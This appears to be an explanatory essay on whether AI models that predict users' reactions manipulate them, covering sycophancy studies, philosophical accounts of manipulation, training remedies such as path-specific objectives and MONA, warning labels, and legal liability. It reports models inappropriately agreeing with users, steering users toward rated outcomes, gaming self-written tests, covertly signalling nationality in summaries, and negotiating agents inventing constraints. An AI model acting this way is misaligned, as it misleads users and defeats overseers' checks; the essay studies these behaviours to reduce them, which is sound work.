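More recent tests vary the information a trained model is given about its user, instead of training it on users' reactions, and check whether its replies change. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user when it should correct or question them. They gave the messages to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, with different information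 about the user.

A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, made inappropriate agreement 6.97 percentage points more common on average. Someone else's profile made little difference. The user's own profile increased agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Its effect shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science came between the profile and the message.

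So the models were responding to what the profile said about this user, but they didn't necessarily agree because they predicted that she would like it. The profile might also have made her claim seem more reasonable, or led the models to imitate her outlook. Long personal conversations also increased inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different fictional person, which predictions about this user can't easily explain.

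Another result looks more like an effect of users' expected reactions. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. A model trained to avoid annoying people would behave like this. The models could also have learned this from human writing, since people often give way to someone who won't listen.

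If training makes models too agreeable, the reason may not simply be that people prefer agreement. In the three collections of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people favoured the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often when agreement was appropriate. The researchers also trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony. One set of instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views". Inappropriate agreement was 39.88% after this training and 36.93% after training on the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had mixed effects. No users reacted to the replies during this training, so a model can become more agreeable without anyone selecting its replies for their actual effects on people.

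Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) found less pandering in *The Company You Keep*. They wrote 192 messages in which users sought approval for their own manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour. Four models corrected the user in 90.36% of their replies and reinforced the behaviour in only 3.78%. Models that always picked the most pleasing reply would presumably have approved far more often. But one of the four, Qwen3-Next, reinforced the behaviour in 23.44% of the mildest cases, though it corrected the user in all of the most serious ones. The mild cases were morally ambiguous, so some of that approval may have been reasonable.

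### Does manipulation require an intention?

Suppose a model trained on ratings encourages a dependent user to keep drinking. Whether it has manipulated him depends on whether manipulation has to be intentional, as many philosophers think it does. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake, such as adopting a false belief or an inappropriate desire or emotion. A scammer who poses as a relative in trouble, for example, intends the victim to believe something false.

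The main argument for counting influence as manipulation only if it is intended is that this excludes accidents. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship centred on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him.

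Intention also helps to separate manipulative from innocent uses of the same words. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson nevertheless think a machine can manipulate people without anyone intending it. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, as measured by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing everyone extreme right-wing propaganda and adverts for guns, because sympathetic and horrified viewers both keep watching. The engineer never wanted this. They still count it as manipulation if the algorithm's behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the algorithm behaves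 that way. The second condition excludes Daniel's stranger, because the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that pursues a goal through means that weren't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. This definition doesn't require manipulation to bypass reason. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing it, and people often accept what others tell them without much deliberation, which is usually harmless. The goal can be the function of a design rather than anyone's intention. For example, a website owner might let software test several page designs and adopt the one that sells most. If the winning design uses exploitative tricks, Klenk would call it manipulative even though the owner only wanted a good page.

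Under Klenk's definition, even good arguments can be manipulative. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Suppose training favoured the Mondays reply because users liked it, and would have favoured an uninformative reply if they had liked that more. Klenk could then call the reply manipulative even though everything in it is true. Pepp and her co-authors could not call it manipulative if it left the planning officer's reasoning intact.

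The two accounts also differ over mixed motives. OpenAI says it rewards correct and helpful answers as well as popular ones, so the aim of informing people helps explain what its models write. Klenk describes manipulators as *completely* indifferent to that aim, which most assistants don't seem to be. For Pepp and her co-authors, a tendency to bypass reason need only be part of the explanation, so good motives in the rest of the training wouldn't be a defence.

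Klenk's definition seems too broad in other cases. If an assistant writes gently to calm a frightened patient, the gentleness isn't there to reveal reasons, yet few people would call it manipulation. Klenk accepts that it is still hard to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. Noggle's account doesn't count the gentle writing as manipulation, because nobody intends the patient to make a mistake. But it also seems to imply that the model that encourages the drinker isn't manipulating him, unless someone can show that the model itself intended him to make a mistake, perhaps with the fixed-effect test. Noggle's supporters can still say that the model harmed the drinker and that its developer was negligent, so they give up less than Klenk suggests by not calling it manipulation.

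All of these accounts exclude influence that had nothing to do with why the assistant sent the reply. None of them implies that an assistant becomes a manipulator just by getting better at prediction.

### Can a good predictor still give advice?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues against a firm line between counsel and manipulation, partly on the grounds that people feel less free to the extent that something else predicts their choices. Someone who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them want food may feel slightly "puppeteered" by it. The planning officer's decision might look like one more physical process to an AI that could predict her every reaction. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody asks whether the rocks are deciding for themselves.

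Byrnes also argues that people who learn to change what others want generally use the skill, and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership instead of manipulation. The practical worry is that an AI that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone might redescribe its own behaviour in the same way. Byrnes declines to say whether this applies to language models.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, replied in the comments that there probably is a real distinction to find. Wentworth argues that a general intelligence solves big problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that each part of the mind could do its own job more easily by taking over the others. For example, the part trying to dry a sweater before a party might take so much attention that the person forgets about looking nice. A mind whose parts did this all the time could never finish anything complicated.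 So every general intelligence must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and perhaps the same principle would work between an AI and a person.

Wentworth calls this argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it leaves the principle unspecified. Byrnes answered that minds don't have such separate parts, since people keep the larger goal in view while working on a detail. Wentworth replied that people often lose sight of it. The idea is also difficult to apply to advice. A part of a mind has a job to do, so there is something definite that the other parts shouldn't overwrite, but the planning officer is still working out what she wants.

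Another commenter proposed a test that doesn't depend on free will, which is whether the outcome depends on who is listening. If an AI wants everyone to choose a future full of pink ponies, it will tailor its arguments to each listener, and you can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener. If it is giving honest counsel, you need to know the listener to predict what they will decide. The models that Williams and colleagues trained do badly on this test, because they gave different users very different advice only to get the same outcome from each, a high rating. The test works best for decisions on which people can reasonably differ, because when a question has one right answer, as in mathematics, a good teacher also wants every pupil to reach it.

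P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives a more general reason to think that we can predict what people will do and still reason with them. It distinguishes two attitudes we can take towards people. In the participant attitude, we argue with them, resent their insults and feel grateful for their kindness. In the objective attitude, we see them as something to manage, treat or train. We tend to take the objective attitude towards people who are too ill or too young to reason with, but we can take it towards anyone. Strawson argued that we could keep the participant attitude even if everything people did had a prior cause. After thirty years of marriage, a woman may know exactly how her husband will object to a holiday plan, and still listen to him and change the plan if he is right.

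This is a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently accurate model of someone makes the distinction meaningless. Current assistants may not have attitudes of either kind, but we can still look for the difference in their behavior. Suppose the planning officer responds to the Mondays reply by saying that she would lose part of her pension if she left before June. An assistant could have predicted this whether it was reasoning with her or managing her. If it is reasoning with her, it will consider whether the pension changes its advice, whereas if it is managing her, it will treat the pension as an obstacle and look for a better way to get her to resign.

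Strawson's argument doesn't remove Byrnes's practical worry. Managing people may be easier than reasoning with them for a system that predicts them well, especially if its training rewards only the conversation's outcome.

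## Can an assistant avoid choosing effects by ignoring or disclosing its predictions?

An assistant may manage people instead of reasoning with them because its training rewarded the results. One proposed remedy lets the assistant predict that the planning officer will resign, but changes the training so that her resignation can't increase its reward. Her decision would then no longer help explain the reply, and any influence the reply had on her decision would be incidental.

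Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out how to do this for AI agents in general. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what one wants from it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it may be unethical for a designer even to write down what users should believe. The planning officer's decision about whether to resign seems delicate in the same way.

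### Removing the credit for her decision

Suppose a developer hopes to discourage flattery by asking users to rate the assistant's advice a month later. Users who have resigned are still elated and rate the advice 10 points higher, so the expected rating is the quality of the advice plus 10 times the user's chance of resigning. The same formula described the earlier system that rewarded resignation, although nobody at this company wants anyone to resign.

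The developer could remove the incentive in four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what causes the rating. One path runs reply → quality → rating, and another runs reply → her decision → rating. There is also an arrow from quality to her decision, because good advice can change her mind.
2. Mark every path that runs from the reply through her decision to the rating. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if such a path runs through it.
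3. Pick a default action, such as silence, and estimate what she would decide after it. In the example, she has a 40% chance of resigning.
4. Score each reply by its own quality, but with her decision set to what it would have been under the default:

$$\text{score}(a) = R(\text{quality}_a, \text{decision}_{\text{default}}).$$

| Reply | Quality | Chance of resigning | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
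|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: savings | 9 | 30% | 12 | 13 |
| B: question | 8 | 45% | 12.5 | 12 |
| C: Mondays | 7 | 60% | 13 | 11 |

Ordinary training favours C, the worst advice, because it produces the most resignations, while the path-specific score favours A. The score uses the fixed-effect test for intention as a training rule. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent can be interpreted as not intending to affect the delicate state, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense.

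The developer removed the reply's effect on the planning officer's decision from the calculation, but the reply still has that effect. Reply A lowers her chance of resigning from 40% to 30%, so among a thousand users like her, about 100 fewer would resign than if the assistant had said nothing.

A toy example in the paper shows what the method does prevent. An agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to push the planning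 officer into resigning, but if she resigned anyway, it could help her set up as an illustrator.

### When side effects are harmful too

Removing the incentive to influence something delicate makes a system safe only if that thing is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but withstands fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions.

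They tested the method on simulated recommender systems, where stability fails. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The researchers regularly copied the systems that earned the most clicks and discarded the worst, which rewarded systems for making users' tastes more predictable. Scoring the systems as if they had not affected users' tastes reduced the drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, so it narrows their tastes even without an incentive.

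Advice could have the same problem. If the clearest explanation of the planning officer's finances is also the one that frightens her most, a system that chooses explanations for clarity alone will frighten her. Farquhar and colleagues call such results incentivised side effects and leave them for future work.

The method also requires prediction, because the developer has to estimate what the user would have decided after the default action to calculate the score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't identify the required quantity when effects unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Psychological states such as beliefs are also hard to observe.

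The choice of default can matter too, as it did in the search for a neutral reply. It makes no difference in the table, because her decision adds the same amount to every score. But suppose the assistant can send a household budget, worth 9 points if she stays and 4 if she resigns, or a guide to self-employment, worth 5 if she stays and 9 if she resigns. If the default is silence, she has a 40% chance of resigning, so the budget scores 7 and the guide 6.6. If the default is instead that she never asked, the chance is 50%, and the guide scores higher, with 7 points to the budget's 6.5.

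A simpler option is to freeze the delicate state as it was before the reply. This needs no forecast, but it can cause trouble over a longer relationship, as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) suggests. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates each new one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Always using his original preferences prevents this, which seems right. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

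Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI's best action was often to do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Training on approval instead of outcomes

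A more recent method avoids modelling the user's decision by limiting how far ahead training optimises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reply can earn credit for rewards that arrive several steps later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each step separately. An overseer can give extra reward to a step that seems likely to be useful later, but must judge this without seeing what happens.

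"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" describes an experiment in which a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned points for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on separate, better tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for making the next step easier. With MONA, the model earned fewer points in training but wrote better programs.

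An assistant trained this way would have less reason to use one reply to prepare a user to rate a later one highly. That should help in Williams and colleagues' gambling setup, where the higher ratings came later in the conversation. But it wouldn't help if the user immediately rewards flattery, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single reply. They also note that the system would still have an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, and that it might have learned bad behavior elsewhere.

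Another MONA experiment shows how easily outcomes can get back into the reward. A model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, while MONA didn't. But the signalling returned when a summary's approval depended on whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it.

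This conflicts with a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of each reply's consequences. Hindsight should make flattery less attractive, because raters would see its effects, but it would also give the assistant credit for what the user does next. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight and would address sycophancy by other means. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, though, because better monitoring should be enough for now and MONA may reduce performance.

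### Penalising any change in what the user wants

Instead of ignoring changes in the user, an assistant could try to avoid causing them. Max Harms, who studies how to build AI that accepts correction, proposed a stopgap of this kind, which Byrnes discusses in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The AI would compare what the person values after its action with what they would have valued had it done nothing, and receive a penalty for the difference. A simple version would be

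$$\text{score}(a) = \text{help}(a) - \lambda \, D(\text{values}_a, \text{values}_{\text{nothing}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of values are and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Harms doesn't claim that this separates good counsel from manipulation. It penalises both, and would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

Byrnes objected that Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in what a person values for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. Under that rule, the AI could tell you that a shop is closed, and you would drop your plan to go there without valuing anything differently. But it shouldn't change how much you care about pigs by telling you harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that the objection might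 have been an overstatement, but still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into an AI's motives.

Harms's reply works well for closed shops. If the planning officer learns that her savings will run out in March, she may drop her plan to resign while caring about security and independence as much as before. The reminder about Mondays is harder to classify, because it might help her predict how another year in the job would feel or it might make her care less about security. People who ask for advice often haven't settled how much such things matter to them, so there may be no fixed values to compare.

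In the pig example, the penalty would also count against giving an accurate answer to someone who asks how farmers keep pigs, because the answer may make them care more about pigs. Harms seems willing to accept this drawback. He is understandably worried about an AI that warps people's values through a series of true statements. But most people would want an honest answer to their question, even if it might change them.

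Another problem arises if someone else is trying to influence the user. Suppose a recruiter is about to flatter the planning officer into caring more about status than about illustration. The recruiter would succeed if the assistant did nothing, so the assistant would be penalized for helping the officer resist. The assistant would also still be choosing replies by their predicted effects, as it would under the rule of staying as close as possible to silence.

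### Can an indifferent assistant explain anything?

Byrnes thinks that an AI with no preference about what people end up wanting would match our intuitions about manipulation, but rejects the idea because such an AI would be a poor teacher. Byrnes wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about the dangers of AI, and explain them to us. To do this well, it has to notice where we are confused and look for a better explanation, like a "disagreeable nerd" who wants us to get it right. It would then be optimising what people believe, which affects what they want.

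One commenter asked whether the AI could optimise for people fully understanding its evidence and arguments, but not for what they conclude. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to get round the prejudice. This is the distinction between aiming at understanding and aiming at a verdict, applied to training. On the causal diagram, it means dividing the change in the user into two parts:

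$$\text{reply} \to \text{understanding} \to \text{verdict} \to \text{reward}.$$

The developer would reward the assistant directly for helping the planning officer understand her finances, and remove any reward that depends on whether she stays or leaves. The assistant could then work hard to explain her finances, and try again if she misread a figure, without gaining from either decision.

This answers the objection that indifference makes for bad explanations, because the assistant isn't indifferent to whether she understands. But the explanation still isn't neutral, since an assistant that explains her savings thoroughly and her unhappiness briefly will push her towards staying. To avoid this, the developer would have to reward understanding of everything that bears on her decision, and someone would have to list those things.

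The developer also has to measure understanding without treating agreement as a sign of it. A rater who thinks resigning would be foolish may assume that any user who still wants to resign hasn't understood, and the reward would again depend on what the user decides. It would be safer to check whether the user can say when her money runs out, what she would gain by leaving, and what new fact would change her mind, since people can answer these questions correctly whichever way they decide.

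Another commenter noted that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist is also a disagreeable nerd who wants you to understand. Rewarding understanding doesn't make the content true, so the developer would have to check its accuracy separately.

Byrnes's concern is most serious when a wrong decision would be disastrous. If an AI discovered that its successor was dangerous, and its developers understood the evidence but ignored it, an AI that cared only about understanding would do nothing more. A third commenter suggested allowing some exceptions, provided the AI is open about them and doesn't push hard. An AI helping to write the rules for future models could leave a note explaining why it expects a particular rule to work badly, but shouldn't frame the whole discussion to get that rule changed. For ordinary advice about jobs, it seems reasonable to accept that some people will understand and still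 choose badly.

### Is it an excuse not to predict?

An assistant's effects might be foreseeable even if it makes no predictions about its users. A developer might prefer such an assistant because it would have no foreseen effects to answer for, but people who arrange not to know something have a weaker excuse than people who couldn't have known it.

Criminal law has a doctrine for this, known as wilful ignorance or wilful blindness. A courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs, but avoids looking so that he can later deny knowing, may be as guilty as one who looked. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described two basic requirements: the person must believe that a fact is probably true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that wilful ignorance is only sometimes as bad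 as knowledge, depending on how seriously the person failed in their duty to inform themselves before acting.

An experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007 shows how convenient ignorance can be. One participant chose how much money they and another person would get. In the basic version, they could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or they could each get $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants could see their own payments but not the other person's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both. Participants could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

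About 44% didn't click. When the payments were in fact the same as in the basic version, only about 38% chose the equal split. So some people who would have been fair if they had known the consequences seem to have preferred not to know, though some may have failed to click out of haste or lack of interest. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small, with 19 people choosing in the basic version and 32 in the other.

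A developer is in a similar position if it suspects that one style of career advice leads many more people to resign and could easily test this, but chooses not to because it likes the ratings that style gets. Under Sarch's view, how bad this is would depend on the stakes and how easy the test was. A developer that had never suspected the effect would not be wilfully ignorant, though it might be careless.

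Some reasons for not predicting are much better. To predict how a particular user will react, an assistant may need to build a detailed profile of her, which she may not want. Ignorance can also protect users from bad incentives, as in the earlier example where exploiting the gameable users was advantageous only if the model could identify them accurately.

But an assistant that can't predict distress can't prevent it either. If it couldn't recognize signs of severe vulnerability, it would have to treat vulnerable users like everyone else. It also couldn't tell that a blunt answer about the risk of stroke would terrify one patient and reassure another who hates having information withheld.

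The same problem arises if the developer lets the assistant predict distress but removes all the credit for reducing it. But restoring too much credit would teach the assistant to hide bad news. Suppose the man asking about his operation could get one of three replies. A blunt one has quality 9 and causes 6 units of distress, a kind one has quality 9 and causes 2, and an evasive one has quality 5 and causes none. If the score is quality minus distress, the kind reply scores highest, with 7. If distress counts three times as much, the kind reply scores only 3 and the evasive one scores highest, with 5.

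A safer approach would be to follow the rule of due care and use the prediction only to choose between equally informative replies. The assistant would then choose the kind reply over the blunt one, however much weight it gives to distress, and would never choose the evasive one. It would still be choosing an effect, since it picks the kind reply because it expects less distress, but nearly every patient would want it to choose that effect.

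### Does it help to warn the user?

If an assistant is going to influence people anyway, it could at least tell them so. Disclosure removes one common complaint about manipulation, that the influence is hidden. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether disclosure also weakens the influence, in a study of 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

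The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chat. One had no label. The others had a banner that stayed above the conversation throughout:

- The basic label said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The sycophancy label said that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The impact label added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

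The basic label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These changes were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither of the stronger labels changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

The labels also didn't reliably change what people thought about the conflict. With the impact label, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship hardly changed (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.09).

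The paper's title overstates the contrast. People's belief that they were right fell by 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 fall in how objective they thought the chatbot was, though only the second was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the results don't rule out a benefit of that size on people's belief that they were right from either of the stronger labels. They do rule out a benefit that large from the impact label on willingness to repair the relationship. Everyone also talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence the labels could have removed. Even so, a developer that relied on such a label to protect users would have little evidence that it works.

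Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the labels didn't change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general without thinking that this one is flattering them. If that is the problem, a more specific disclosure might work better. The assistant could tell the planning officer that people in her position resign more often after reading about their Mondays than after reading about their savings. But this disclosure is itself a prediction about people like her, and in the experiment where an AI predicted people's choices, their behaviour moved towards its predictions.

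The assistant could instead show her both openings and say that the order tends to affect what people decide. Unlike a general warning, this would let her see the reply she would otherwise have missed. The experiment with banners didn't test anything like this.

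## Who answers for the effects: the assistant, the developer or the user?

Suppose the assistant shows the planning officer both openings and tells her that the order matters. She resigns anyway, and by spring she regrets it. She might want to blame someone, to be compensated, or to know whether anyone should have been more careful. These are different complaints. Blame is moral criticism of whoever acted badly. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or to accept a punishment, and a company can be liable even if no single employee is to blame. A duty to take care applies before anything has gone wrong, and a developer can breach it even if no harm results.

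Today's assistants are poor candidates for blame. When we blame people, we expect them to offer an excuse, apologise or behave differently next time. An assistant can write an apology, but the model that answers the next user is usually unchanged. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is more open to holding AI systems responsible. He compares them to corporations, which we hold responsible although they have no feelings of their own. On this view, an AI system could be responsible if it could make moral judgements and control its actions accordingly. If List is right, assistants may one day qualify. Unlike an assistant, though, a corporation has money to lose and employees who care about losing it.

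The assistant's lack of money matters for liability too. In *The Phantom Agent*, the law professors Gervais and Nay point out that several American states would allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even then, someone with a claim would sue the company, not the AI.

An assistant can take care with users by looking for a kinder wording or checking that they have understood a figure, and its developer can test how reliably it does so. But the assistant can't owe anyone a legal duty. Similarly, safety standards describe what a lift must do, but the people who build and maintain the lift have the duty to meet them.

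The planning officer has responsibilities too. If she told the assistant she had eight months of savings when she had three, much of what followed is her own doing. Her mistake wouldn't excuse a careless developer, although courts often reduce compensation when the injured person was also careless. It is harder to hold her responsible for failing to resist an influence she couldn't have noticed.

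### How the law grades states of mind

Criminal law often punishes the same harm more or less severely depending on what the person was thinking. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, sorts these states of mind into four grades. Talking someone out of a job isn't a crime, so the examples in the table only illustrate the differences between the grades.

| State of mind | What it means for a harmful result | A developer whose assistant gives career advice |
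|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to bring it about | Trains the assistant to make users resign |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain it will happen | Releases the assistant knowing that a particular user will almost certainly resign |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | Reads tests showing that many users resign and regret it, and releases the assistant anyway |
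| Negligence | The person should have known of such a risk | Never runs the test that a careful developer would have run |

The first two grades correspond roughly to Bentham's direct and oblique intention. In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. There is no such code for murder, so judges had to decide how much foresight is enough. The leading case is *Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution didn't claim he wanted to hurt the child. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords thought this instruction confused intention with recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

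Under *Woollin*, if killing or seriously injuring someone wasn't the defendant's purpose, a jury may find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this. Even then the jury doesn't have to find intention. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated such foresight as strong evidence of intention, not as intention itself. English law's concept of intention is therefore much narrower than Sidgwick's, which included even probable consequences.

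American civil law has a similar rule for deliberate injuries. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a woman said that a five-year-old boy had pulled a garden chair away as she was sitting down. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could be liable without wanting to hurt her, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

These rules work badly for a developer with millions of users. At the rate reported in *Who's in Charge?*, 100,000 conversations will almost certainly include some with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which courts often follow, suggests that the developer hasn't intended those distortions. It would limit the substantial-certainty rule to cases where someone knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group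 in one place. Otherwise, every company that builds a long enough tunnel would count as intentionally injuring its workers, since it can be sure that somebody will get hurt. The limit seems right, but it means that a developer can predict the total harm it causes almost perfectly and still be at most reckless.

Most claims against developers will therefore be about negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen anything. The person suing has to show that the developer owed them a duty, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused them a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer need not have been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A precaution is required if

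$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost a developer $200,000 to compare two styles of career advice and drop the worse one. If the worse style leads 1 user in 1,000 to make a mistake that costs $20,000, then 100,000 users will lose $2 million between them. By Hand's formula, the developer should run the test.

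The planning officer would probably still lose in court. Judges in both countries are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by careless words, unless the speaker had taken on a special responsibility, as an accountant does for a client. This is one reason the important lawsuits against chatbot companies are about deaths.

### Can the law attribute an intention to an assistant?

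Gervais and Nay argue that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. Courts already do this for corporations, and they enforce contracts that software makes without human review. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had looked serious. Gervais and Nay argue that in each case the law uses intention to decide who should bear a loss or a punishment. They would do the same for AI, but hold the developer or the business that deployed the system responsible for the system's conduct.

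They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, whether it persists in its goals, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. They also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build server software while the researchers broke things around it, for example by corrupting its files. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost pressures that weren't in their instructions.

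The second experiment is useful evidence about foreseeability, because a company that knows its agents bluff when they negotiate can't claim to be surprised when one misleads a customer. Neither experiment shows that an assistant intends the effects its advice has on users, because the agents were pursuing goals the researchers had assigned.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposing view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think that because AI programs can harm people without having intentions, the law should hold the people who build and use them to an objective standard such as reasonable care. In American defamation law, for example, a politician who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents the statement, there may be nobody with that state of mind,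 but one can still ask whether the company took reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from making things up.

Neither side would put the assistant on trial, and Gervais and Nay reject criminal guilt for machines because a machine can't be punished, deterred or shamed. The two sides differ over whether it helps to attribute an intention to the system when deciding who is liable. Attributing one adds little in a negligence case, because a court can ask directly what the developer should have foreseen. It could matter more for fraud, which requires an intention to deceive.

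But the five factors are a poor guide to what a system intends. A system that is hard to explain, or that talks to children, may need stricter rules, but neither fact is evidence of what it is aiming at. The system that scored only the quality of its advice and the one that also scored the planning officer's chance of resigning could be equally independent, persistent, opaque and trusted, and both would be giving the same kind of advice. The five factors therefore wouldn't distinguish them, though the fixed-effect test would. A court needs the kind of evidence that test provides to decide whether an assistant was trying to make her resign, but it could decide who pays without relying on the idea of intention.

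### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act includes an outright ban on some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. It does so with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
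3. It distorts their behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned subliminal techniques only if they were used "in order to" distort behaviour, so a company could have escaped the ban by showing that it had another aim. The final text adds "or the effect", which extends the ban to distortions that nobody intended, including ones that nobody foresaw.

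However, the word "purposefully" still comes before "manipulative". The most natural reading is that the technique has to be purposefully manipulative, but the distortion can be merely an effect. Recital 29, in the Act's introduction, supports this by explaining that the company need not have intended any significant harm. It also suggests that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. Foreseeability therefore has a role, even though the article doesn't mention it.

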